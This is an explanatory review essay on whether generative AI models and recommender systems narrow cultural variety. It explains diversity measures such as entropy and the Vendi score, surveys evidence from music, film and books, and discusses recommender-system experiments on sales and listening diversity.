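# Do generative models trained on past successes narrow cultural variety?

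## How is cultural variety measured?

Generative AI models produce new text, images, music or video after training on a very large body of existing work. People made most of that work, and much of it reached the training data because somebody had already chosen to publish, share or praise it. As more writers, designers and musicians use these models, researchers have asked whether this is making culture less varied. They call the feared outcome homogenisation, meaning that works by different people grow more alike.

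The concern starts with how developers build the models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing work. A language model, for example, receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the author used more probable. After many such adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, well or badly. In post-training, developers tune the model towards outputs that people rate well. Often they ask raters to choose between two answers, train a separate program called a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the generative model until its outputs score higher. This tuning makes the model more useful, but its outputs usually become less varied.

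In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, fifty times each. They reported that the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a nearly identical request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers (80.5 per cent). Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers came next, each in fewer than one answer in five. Neither team collected metaphors from people, so nobody knows how many human writers would also have chosen a river, which is a very old comparison.

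Even if people would have done much better, a pile of river metaphors is some way from a poorer culture. The argument that AI narrows culture needs four claims:

1. Models' outputs are less varied than the work they learned from. Testing this means comparing a model's outputs with human work on the same task.
2. People who use models converge on one another. Here the comparison is between people working with AI and people working without it.
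3. The published body of work narrows. The evidence has to come from books, papers, songs and websites that appeared before and after AI came into wide use.
4. Later models, trained partly on that narrower work, inherit the loss and deepen it. This takes several generations of models to observe.

Evidence of narrowing on one of these measures does not show narrowing on the next. For example, a model that always writes about rivers does little to narrow poetry if poets leave the rivers out of their finished poems.

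### What counts as variety

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how fields such as ecology, economics and energy planning use the word "diversity" and found the same three properties underlying those uses. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. In everyday use, "variety" covers all three properties and is roughly a synonym for "diversity".

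A radio station that plays five genres has more variety than one that plays three. The first station has little balance if nine in ten of its songs come from a single genre, and little disparity if all five genres are kinds of house music. Stirling argued that diversity requires variety, balance and disparity, and that none of them is sufficient alone. In one of his examples, twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

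The other two properties also depend on disparity, because any count of kinds presupposes a judgement about which differences matter. Stirling pointed out that "renewable energy" can be one category or half a dozen. So can "electronic music", and an analyst who splits it will find more variety in the same record collection than one who does not. Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely sound way, but he offered a formula anyway. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) notes that this formula has flaws. The survey found language researchers using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. About half of the measures did not fit Stirling's scheme. Among those that did, counting categories and averaging distances were the most common approaches, and almost none looked at balance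 alone.

Diversity is a property of a collection, whereas novelty is a property of a single work and depends on what came before it. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) give the example of a population with one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates, which contains something unusual but has hardly any diversity. Conversely, a theatre festival that revives a Greek tragedy, a Noh play and a Restoration comedy is diverse but offers nothing new.

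Quality is also separate from variety. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people preferred typical designs at first and came to like unusual ones only after repeated exposure, so a narrowing culture could please its audience for quite a while. Random strings of letters vary enormously but are worthless. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation is welcome depends on the task. For example, a question about the capital of France has one good answer, while a brainstorming session should have many.

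Anyone who claims that culture has narrowed has to specify whose culture and which kind of variety they mean. Production diversity is the variety of what people make, and consumption diversity is the variety of what they read, watch or hear. Musicians can release more kinds of song every year while listeners spend more of their hours on the same few. Recommender systems, which sit between production and consumption, use the past choices of each user and others to predict what that user will pick next, and rank songs, films or products accordingly. Diversity can also be measured within one person's output or listening (individual diversity) or across a whole population (collective diversity).

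The remaining distinction is between surface form and ideas. Two stories may share no sentence and still have the same plot. Dhingra's review of the research reports that AI-written stories vary in wording but repeat plot elements. Two computer programs can likewise differ in every line and do the same job.

### Three measures

Suppose that every item in a collection belongs to one kind, and let p be the share of items in each kind. The effective number of kinds is

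exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the kinds. The quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about the kind of an item drawn at random. Taking the exponential turns the uncertainty back into a count: the number of equally common kinds that would leave one just as uncertain.

If a station gives each of five genres 20 per cent of its time, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, and the effective number is 5. If one genre instead takes 60 per cent and the other four take 10 per cent each, the large genre contributes 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.31 to the entropy and the small ones contribute 4 × 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.92. The total is 1.23, and exp(1.23) is about 3.4. The station still plays five genres, but its programme is about as diverse as one that divides its time equally among three or four.

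The ecologist Lou Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains why the exponential matters. A community of sixteen equally common species is, to any ordinary way of thinking, twice as diverse as a community of eight. Its effective number is indeed twice as large, while its entropy, with logarithms to base two, only goes from 3 to 4. Jost also shows that the formula is one member of a family whose members differ in how much weight they give to common kinds. At one end lies the plain count, which ignores shares altogether. A popular version that leans towards the common kinds is 1/Σp². The three can disagree about which of two stations is the more diverse:

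| Shares of airtime | Plain count | exp(−Σ p ln p) | 1/Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five genres, 20% each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five genres, 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Three genres, one third each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lopsided station beats the three-genre station on the plain count and on the entropy formula, and loses to it on 1/Σp².

Decisions about what to count matter as much as the formula. In the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the effective number of metaphors for time was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors each, and most of these came from five of the fifteen models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86, and 85 per cent of them compared time to a river.

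Many works do not come with a label, and for those researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text, image or recording so that similar items receive similar lists. One can think of each list as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual way to compare two items is cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The mean pairwise distance of n items is the average dissimilarity over every pair:

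2/(n(n−1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Average pairwise distance is easy to compute and explain, and it is the most common embedding-based measure in language research. One weakness is that it hardly changes when a culture with many kinds loses half of them. In a large collection divided equally among m completely different kinds, the average is roughly 1 − 1/m, so going from four kinds to two lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5, but going from a hundred to fifty lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

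The other weakness is that an average cannot show how differences combine. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Two items have a similarity of 1 if both colour and shape match, 0.5 if only one matches, and 0 if neither does. A collection of half red circles and half blue squares has an average dissimilarity of 0.5. A collection with equal parts of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares has the same average, even though it contains every combination of colour and shape.

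Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score separates them. It begins with a square table K that holds the similarity between every pair of the n items. Dividing K by n and extracting its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers λ that add up to one, each recording how much of the collection lies along one independent direction of difference. The score applies the effective-number formula to these in place of shares:

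exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi Score equals n if no two of the n items have anything in common and 1 if all are identical. For the coloured shapes, it is 2 for the collection with two combinations and about 2.8 for the one with four. If items fall into kinds that share nothing, the eigenvalues are the kinds' shares of the collection, so the lopsided radio station still scores 3.4. Signal-processing researchers call this quantity the effective rank of the table. The score rises with any kind of difference, including errors and noise, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

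Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They built sets of 10,000 items, varied only the number of kinds, their evenness or the distance between them, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its agreement with the right order fell to roughly half. The Vendi score did better in both settings, and Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. No measure was right in every test. The results also depended on the embedding model. An embedding that captures style could not register differences in meaning, so the choice of embedding affects whether a researcher measures variety in surface form or in ideas.

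These tools rely on the same technology whose effects they measure. Trained models produce embeddings, and Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label their metaphors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. They argue that as such models get better at identifying a culture's current state, they get worse at predicting its future, because the models now take part in that culture.

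### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

A similarity score means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as convergent if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8, and compared pairs of answers to the same request with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. Against that baseline, almost any two metaphors about time look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains even against the stricter baseline, but without human answers it is unclear whether that convergence is unusual.

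The study of websites by Boussioux and colleagues has a similar gap. Seventy-three graduate students used AI tools to build sites for 73 different real businesses, and the grading rewarded original design. The effective number of designs was 12.0 by a version of the Vendi score. Sorting the sites into six clusters gave 8.0 or 6.0, depending on the formula. The effective number of business types was 21.6, but the difference doesn't show that the designs were narrow. The 21.6 comes from labels that treat any two types of business as wholly different, while the 12.0 counts similar designs as partly the same and would be lower for that reason alone. The study also had no sites built without AI for comparison, and many small businesses were already using templates.

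Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) describes four listeners who each play a different song until a recommender system moves them all to an equal mix of two of those songs. Each listener's effective number of songs doubles from 1 to 2, while the group's halves from 4 to 2. In Jost's mathematics, the diversity of the pooled listening equals the average diversity within listeners multiplied by the effective number of distinct listeners, which is 1 × 4 before the change and 2 × 1 after it. A company that measures only individual users would therefore report more variety, even though total sales had narrowed to two songs.

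In field experiments, recommender systems have both increased and decreased diversity. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that two systems that recommended what similar customers had bought made each person's purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse. In a podcast experiment, each person's listening became less diverse while total listening became more diverse.

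The timing of measurement can also reverse the result. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using records from Amazon and Last.fm. The simulated users accepted recommendations at a set rate, and the recommender system retrained at intervals on the resulting choices. At the end of the simulation, users who accepted more recommendations could appear to have more diverse habits. But with that rate held fixed, individual diversity among the same users fell over time under every system tested. The simulated users chose by a formula whenever they ignored a recommendation, so the study is stronger evidence about how to measure diversity than about real shoppers or listeners.

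## Was culture growing more uniform before generative AI?

Long before generative AI, people complained that all songs sounded the same and that cinemas showed nothing but sequels. If they were right, culture could have become less varied since 1990 without AI playing any part. Researchers have checked these complaints using digital archives of recordings, lyrics and sales charts. Most hit films now continue an earlier film, unlike a generation ago. Popular songs have become simpler in several ways, but the evidence that they have steadily grown more alike is weak. Meanwhile, the number of new songs, films, books and television series has multiplied.

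### Recorded music

In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. The recordings came from a catalogue of rock, pop, hip hop, metal and electronic music that included songs that were never hits. For each beat, they noted which of the twelve notes of the scale were sounding, measured the loudness, and classified the timbre, the colour of the sound, which depends on the instruments and the recording technique.

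The stock of note combinations barely changed in 55 years, and the combinations that were common in one year were common in all the others. But musicians seemed to become more conventional in how they moved between them. Serrà and colleagues built a network linking combinations that follow one another in songs, and measured how often two combinations linked to the same third one are also linked to each other. The figure fell from 0.65 to 0.45, which they interpret as musicians using fewer and more familiar transitions. However, the typical combination had four links throughout, so it is hard to say how much of this change a listener would notice.

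Timbre showed clearer signs of narrowing. From 1965 onwards, common timbres became more common and rare ones rarer. The set of common timbres kept changing, though, so listeners may have kept hearing new sounds while the overall range shrank. Median loudness rose by 9 decibels over the period, but the spread between quieter and louder moments stayed the same.

The results differ for successful songs alone. In *The evolution of popular music*, Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) analysed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, covering 86 per cent of its songs from 1960 to 2010. Software sorted the chord changes and timbres into sixteen recurring patterns, such as "guitar, loud, energetic", which the team used to group the songs into thirteen styles. For each year they calculated the effective number of patterns and of styles, and the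 disparity, meaning how widely the year's songs were spread around their average.

The effective number of patterns and the disparity both fell to a low around 1986, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated the charts. Both then rose to a peak in the early 2000s, largely because of the rise of rap. Mauch and colleagues found no evidence that the music grew steadily more uniform. The choice of dates matters, because a study that stopped in 1986 would have found a decline in variety and one that started then would have found a sharp rise.

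In *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, Parmer and Ahn (2019) compared Hot 100 songs with random samples from the dataset that Serrà and colleagues used, scoring each song for complexity in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. Hits clustered more tightly around a middling level of complexity than other songs did. Hits were no more alike in pitch and rhythm in 2010 than fifty years earlier, but they had grown more alike in loudness. Their similarity in timbre rose and fell from era to era. Timbre became more complex across the dataset as a whole but not among the hits.

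Variety appears to have grown after 2010, at least on the music charts. *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* used weekly charts from ten countries between 1990 and 2015, and split the digital era into periods according to the newest means of distribution. Acoustic diversity fell in the iTunes and YouTube periods and rose significantly once streaming services such as Spotify arrived.

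### Simpler words and tunes

Lyrics show a fairly consistent trend toward more repetition. In *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive*, Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues (2024) collected 353,320 English lyrics from songs released between 1970 and 2020. The share of repeated lines rose in all five genres (rap, R&B, pop, rock and country), and nearly four times as fast in rap as in country. Choruses also took up more of the songs.

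The trend is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All the lyric measures together explained a third of the variation in release year for rap and a quarter for R&B, but only 13 per cent for country, 8 per cent for pop and 7 per cent for rock, so they are a poor guide to when a pop song was written. An *Author Correction* two months later fixed an error in the count of difficult words and reported a decline in vocabulary richness only for rap and R&B.

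Melodies have become simpler too. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) used hand-made transcriptions of the vocal melodies of the five biggest American songs of each year since 1950, 366 songs in total. A program that searched for abrupt changes in the melodies found the strongest around 1975 and 2000. The average step between notes fell from 2.3 semitones before 1975 to 2.0 after 2000, while the singing sped up from about 1.8 notes a second to 2.8. Both pitch and rhythm became more predictable at each break. Five songs a year is a very small sample, and Hamilton and Pearce call the study preliminary.

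They also warn that simpler melodies do not mean simpler music. Listeners may need easy tunes to follow singers who deliver many notes a second, and producers with software that can make almost any sound may put their effort into timbre rather than melody.

Neither of these studies measured how much songs differ from one another. Songs with simple, repetitive lyrics can still be very different from each other, and a chart full of intricate fugues would be complex but uniform. Simplicity does limit how much songs can differ, since fewer distinct tunes can be written with small steps and a narrow range. But for the charts up to 2010, direct comparisons by Mauch and colleagues and by Parmer and Ahn suggest that songwriters had not come close to exhausting the possibilities.

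### Sequels and repeat winners

The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from the top of the sales charts in other media. In *pop culture has become an oligopoly* (Experimental History, 2022), the psychologist Adam Mastroianni counted how many hits belonged to a series or came from somebody who had already had a hit.

| Medium | Hits counted | What counts as a repeat | Earlier share | Later share |
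|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Top 20 each year from 1977 | Sequel, remake, spin-off or other link to an earlier film | About 25% until 2000 | Over 50% every year since 2010 |
| Books | Top 10 each year, 1919–2017 | Author had a top-10 book in the past ten years | A little over half in the 1950s | About 75% |
| Video games | Top 20 each year, 1995–2021 | Part of an existing franchise | 75% or less in the late 1990s | Above 75% every year since 2005 |

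About a third of the 30 most-watched American television programmes since 2000 were spin-offs of another programme on the list or extra broadcasts of the same one. In music, the number of artists on the Hot 100 has been falling for decades. The top 20 films earned about 40 per cent of the top 200's revenue until 2015 and a larger share after that.

Mastroianni admits that he probably missed some connections between older works, which would make the rise look too steep. That could hardly explain the change in film, where the share of repeats rose from a quarter to nearly all in some recent years. A more serious objection is that his lists cover what traditional producers sell. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, expects that YouTube and TikTok videos, blogs and independent music would look very different. Mastroianni agrees in part, and describes the bottom of the charts as "a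 vibrant anarchy".

The counts also measure novelty more than diversity, since one year's sequels may be quite different from one another. Showing that films have become more alike would require comparing their content.

Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, also measured novelty, but from the content of films. He used keywords added by users of the Internet Movie Database to score each American film between 0 and 1, with higher scores for films whose keywords were rare among other films. CBS News reported that the 1960s were the most creative era by this measure. More surprisingly, novelty fell between 1929 and 1950, Hollywood's so-called golden age. Keywords capture little of a film's content, and for most of the period users added them decades after the film's release. A score based on plot summaries does not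 show cinema becoming less inventive.

### More works, and more hits from outsiders

The economist Joel Waldfogel reached a much more optimistic conclusion about the same decades. In *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (2017), he argued that digital technology had made creative work so cheap to produce and distribute that many people no longer needed a record label, publisher or studio. He counted new works and examined how many of the successful ones came from outside the companies that used to decide what reached the public.

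| Medium | New works | Outsiders' share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 50,000 songs in 1988, almost 350,000 in 2007 | Independent labels' share of top-selling albums: 12% in 2000, 35% in 2010 |
| Film | About 500 American features in 1990, nearly 3,000 in 2010 | Independent films' share of revenue: 20% in 2000, about 40% in 2012 |
| Books | 85,000 self-published titles in 2008, almost 400,000 in 2012 | Self-published share of bestsellers: none in 2007, over 10% in 2014 |
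| Television | About 100 new American series in 2000, over 250 a year more recently | Share of top-rated series from outside the big broadcasters and HBO: under 10% in 1970, about 75% in 2010 |

The second column matters because the additional works could have been ones nobody wanted. Waldfogel explains why they weren't by starting with a publisher who accepts a manuscript if its expected earnings exceed its cost. When costs fall, the publisher can accept less promising manuscripts. If the estimates were always right, every additional book would sell worse than the worst of the old ones. But publishers, labels and studios are bad at picking winners, so some of the works they would once have turned down become hits. For music, Waldfogel cites an estimate he made with Luis Aguiar that consumers gained about twenty times as much from a tripling of releases as they would have if the industry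 could predict success perfectly.

This is good evidence that more people can now reach an audience, but weaker evidence of variety, because Waldfogel did not measure how different the new works are. More than 40 per cent of bestselling romance novels in 2014 began as self-published books, but many of them might have much the same plot. Waldfogel also acknowledged, in an interview with the American Economic Association, that the boom might be temporary. Authors may have been publishing a backlog of rejected manuscripts, and companies such as Netflix and Amazon were spending heavily to beat rival platforms.

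National music charts have also grown less alike, although many people expected global streaming to make them converge. *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) compared the Spotify and iTunes charts of 39 countries over four years. From 2017, more songs, artists and record labels appeared in the charts, and the charts differed more between countries. The change began at the top of the charts and was faster there.

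Countries' charts can grow apart, though, without listeners in any one country hearing more kinds of music. Bello and Garcia's result also covers only four years, starting in 2017, so it doesn't show what happened in earlier decades.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree largely because they counted different works. Charts reflect the variety of what people consume and catalogues the variety of what is produced, and the two can move in opposite directions. American film-makers produced about six times as many features in 2010 as in 1990, while sequels and remakes came to dominate the top 20. Audiences therefore had more unusual films to choose from, even as the biggest hits became less varied.

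Hits also differ in character from other songs. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano and colleagues, 2018) covered about 500,000 songs from 1985 to 2015. Songs in general became less happy over that period, but successful ones tended to be happier and more suited to parties than the rest. So researchers cannot infer a trend in all music from a trend in the charts, or vice versa.

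To identify the top television programmes, Mastroianni used audience size, while Waldfogel used viewers' ratings. These measures can give different results without either finding refuting the other. For example, a police drama and its three spin-offs can take several places on the most-watched list in the same year that cable channels and streaming services make most of the highest-rated programmes.

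### What might have caused the narrowing

Market concentration is one of the oldest explanations. When a few companies control what reaches the public, they can avoid risk without losing many customers, so variety should fall as companies merge and recover when small competitors break in. Sreenivasan's low point for film fits this well, since a handful of studios made and released nearly all American films between 1929 and 1950, according to *Wired*'s report on his study, *Number Crunching Shows Old Movies Are More Creative Than New Ones* (2013). The evidence from music fits badly, because Mauch and colleagues found neither the steady decline in chart diversity that some critics of the big record companies had claimed nor much sign of cycles as small labels came and went.

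In UC San Diego's *Sequels, Reboots, Franchises, Oh My! Why Does Pop Culture Feel So Unoriginal?*, the communication scholar Andrew deWaard blames pop culture's lack of originality on finance, particularly hedge funds, asset managers and private equity firms. If he is right, a media company should make more sequels after such investors gain influence over it. Researchers could test that by comparing ownership records with release lists.

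Cost and risk explain more of the evidence. The average film from a major Hollywood studio cost $106 million in 2007, and an executive risking that much wants something audiences already like. A musician who records at home can put a song on iTunes for about $10 and loses little if nobody buys it. Narrowing should therefore be worst in the most expensive forms, while cheap forms should become more varied. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) describes such a split within film, between many small productions whose success is hard to predict and a few safer, expensive ones, often sequels.

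Cost does not explain why bestselling novels increasingly come from authors who have had bestsellers before, since novels are cheap to write. Readers may be responsible. Nobody can sample a million books, so readers fall back on names they know, and this tendency should get stronger as the number of books grows. If that is right, the growth Waldfogel welcomed helped to cause the repetition Mastroianni counted. Varnum, Krems and colleagues (2021), in *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?*, found a consistent pattern in 14,661 American songs from 1958 to 2016. Lyrics were simpler in years with more new songs to choose from, even after they controlled for other social and economic changes. With only 59 yearly averages to compare, they could not show that the number of songs caused the simpler lyrics. Recommendation software could add to the effect by steering people towards what others have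 already chosen.

In a YouGov survey that Mastroianni discusses in Experimental History's *The Decline of Deviance 2* (2026), older generations favoured the music of their own youth, but Gen Z respondents were almost equally likely to choose the 1980s, 1990s, 2000s or 2010s. This does not fit the idea that old work is in demand because an ageing audience prefers what it already knows. In that case, the demand would come mainly from older people, and the young would look for something new.

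Global distribution should make works blander, because a film meant for every country has to avoid puzzling or offending anyone. Hollywood studios edit films for foreign markets. By the same reasoning, national music charts should converge, but Bello and Garcia found that they diverged. Cost may again explain the difference, since a song can make back its money in a single country and a $100 million film usually cannot.

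In *The Decline of Deviance* (2025), Mastroianni attributed the change to prosperity, arguing that people in rich countries have taken fewer risks of every kind since the 1990s because they have more to lose. American teenagers drink and smoke less, crime has fallen, and talented people who might once have struggled as artists take well-paid jobs. Prosperity explains the timing better than the internet does, since the trends were well under way before most Americans had broadband (2007) or a smartphone (about 2012). But it is hard to reconcile with the rise in the number of people making music, films and books. Perhaps many of them keep their jobs and make art in the evenings, which would leave fewer artists who risk their livelihoods on an odd idea, but nobody has measured that.

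### The baseline for judging AI

Showing that AI has made culture less varied requires evidence of a departure from what was already happening, which differed by measure. Repetition in lyrics was already rising, so a higher level in 2026 than in 2020 could be a continuation of that trend. Franchises already held nearly all the top places in film in some years before 2022, so their share has little room to grow, whatever AI does. Music charts had recently become more varied, as acoustic diversity rose with streaming and national charts diverged. A reversal there would be stronger evidence of an effect of AI than another decade of film sequels.

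The bigger problem is that much of this evidence ends too early. The data used by Serrà, Mauch, Parmer and their co-authors end in 2010, the acoustic comparison of ten countries ends in 2015, and Waldfogel's counts end at about the same time. A researcher who finds that new songs in 2026 are more alike than those of 2010 would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the first decade of streaming. The most useful comparisons will apply one measure to the same kind of work every year, starting well before 2022, and will analyze hits separately from other works.

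## What do recommendations and popularity rankings do to variety?

Charts, download counts and recommender systems direct attention towards work that has already succeeded, much as developers tune generative models towards outputs that raters liked. Researchers have tested these tools in randomised trials, some with around a million people. Showing people what others chose concentrates attention on fewer works, while the effect of personalised recommendations depends on what they replace. In one recent experiment, people who could see popularity counts also made less varied work.

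### The feedback loop

The most common recommender in online shops is the collaborative filter, which suggests items that similar customers bought or liked. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" is the best-known example. A collaborative filter uses no information about the items themselves, only records of what people did, and this can create a loop:

1. The system collects past purchases. Popular items have the most records.
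2. For each user, it finds customers with similar records and ranks items by how many of those customers bought them.
3. It shows the user the items at the top, which makes the user more likely to buy them.
4. Those purchases enter the records, and the next ranking counts them as evidence of demand, although the recommendation caused some of them.

Recommendation systems rarely suggest an item that few people have bought, even if some users would enjoy it very much, so it gathers few new purchase records. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for the general pattern in which popular things gain more attention because they are already popular.

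Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduced the loop to a market with two products, white and black. Customers arrive one at a time and each buys one product. Left alone, a customer buys white with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. While white is ahead, the chance that the next customer buys white is

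p(1 − r) + r

and while black is ahead, it is

p(1 − r)

Suppose 70 per cent of customers would choose white for themselves and half accept the recommendation. The two formulas then give 0.85 and 0.35, and white's share of sales eventually settles at one of those values. Fleder and Hosanagar calculated that it settles at 0.85 about 73 per cent of the time. Otherwise, black happens to sell well early on and ends up with 65 per cent of sales, although only 30 per cent of customers preferred it.

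Weaker recommendations cannot overturn a strong preference. If 90 per cent of customers prefer white and a quarter accept the recommendation, white always wins, and its share rises to about 93 per cent. In other cases black occasionally wins, which can leave the market slightly more balanced than before (65 to 35 instead of 70 to 30), but for most combinations of preference and acceptance rates the expected result is a more concentrated market.

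### How everyone can discover more of the same things

Two products are too few to show what happens to individual customers, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers and 50 products, placed on a map of tastes. Customers prefer products near them on the map. At first they know many of the mainstream products in the middle and a few of those near them. A recommendation makes a customer aware of a product and briefly raises the chance that they buy it.

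They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally well and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. A higher Gini coefficient therefore means less balance. It takes no account of how different the products are. These are the averages over 1,000 runs:

| What the system recommended | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
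| The favourite of similar customers | 0.81 |
| The favourite of similar customers, after marking down generally popular products | 0.74 |
| The five best-sellers | 0.85 |
| The median seller | 0.61 |
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |

Recommendation systems in industry commonly mark down popular products in their rankings, and Fleder and Hosanagar were surprised that this did not prevent concentration. In their simulations of such a system, sales became more concentrated in 83 per cent of runs. The average customer still bought more different products (1.83, up from 1.67) and knew of more (6.8, up from 6.0), but many customers were discovering the same ones.

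In *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche*, Slee (2009) used a similar simulation to compare recommendations drawn from one other person with those drawn from all 48 customers. Customers in the larger pool tried more products on average (3.5, against 2.4 in the pairs), but the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was also higher (0.79 against 0.52). Slee likened the customers in the large pool to people on one tall hill, who each see farther than people scattered over many low hills but together see less, because they all look out over the same ground. He picked the two runs to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it happens.

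The simulated outcome depended on how customers responded. The system that gave popular products less weight made sales slightly more diverse when recommendations only told people that a product existed, without making it more tempting, or when customers strongly wanted something different each time. Mild recommendations led customers to products closer to their own tastes, so a more concentrated market could still suit its buyers better.

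### Download counts in an artificial music market

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have succeeded a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this by running the same market several times at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

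Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Knowing more about the songs would not have made the results predictable, since the songs and the kinds of listener were the same in every world.

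Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment once with the songs in a grid in random order and once with them in a single column, the most downloaded at the top. Ranking the songs increased both the inequality and the unpredictability of their success. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the study with 2,930 participants with quite different backgrounds and preferences, and obtained similar results.

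Download counts narrowed listening within each world and made the worlds more different from one another. Separate markets can therefore produce a wide range of hits between them even if each is concentrated, but if everybody sees the same chart, only one set of hits emerges. The experiment may understate the effect in real markets, where advertising and reviews also favour leading songs. It may also overstate it, because participants did not know the bands and so had little existing loyalty to guide their choices.

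### Two trials with opposite results

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested collaborative filters on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, a tenth of visitors saw what else a product's viewers had viewed, another tenth saw what else its buyers had bought, and the rest saw no recommendations. The data covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products, from groceries to films.

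Both systems made total sales more concentrated, and the one that used purchases had the larger effect. It raised the best-selling subcategory's share of sales from 2.2 to 5.6 per cent, and the top five's share from 10.0 to 14.5 per cent. These figures come from about 5,000 purchases, because fewer than 2 per cent of visitors bought anything.

The variety of each person's purchases showed no clear change, but most buyers bought a single item, which leaves little variety to measure. Among films, however, individual customers bought from a wider range of genres with the recommender, while total sales became more concentrated. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

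The podcast trial in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* covered 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed them a shelf of ten podcasts. About half saw podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

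Holtz and colleagues found that personalised suggestions increased podcast streams per user by 29 per cent, mainly because more people started listening. Among those who played at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they chose, a measure of variety, was 11.5 per cent lower. The estimated fall was almost the same among people who would have listened either way, which suggests that it was not mainly caused by the suggestions attracting listeners with narrower interests.

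Meanwhile, listeners became less like one another. Holtz and colleagues measured how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix, and found a 6 per cent increase. Streams also spread more evenly across shows, with a Gini coefficient of 0.642 for the top 1,000 podcasts, compared with 0.692 in the group that was shown popular podcasts. The effects shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some vanished.

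| | Retail trial | Podcast trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the comparison group saw | No recommendations | Podcasts popular in their demographic group |
| What the recommender used | Views or purchases by other shoppers | Music listening and demographic details |
| Updates during the trial | Every three days | None |
| Variety within one person's choices | No clear change | Fell |
| Concentration of total sales or streams | Rose | Fell |

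A recommender's effect on variety across a whole population depends partly on whether it makes people's choices more alike, as Jost's mathematics implies. The retailer's system led similar customers to the same products, so any extra variety in their baskets did not add to the variety of total sales. Spotify's system narrowed each listener's selection, but the selections differed from one listener to another.

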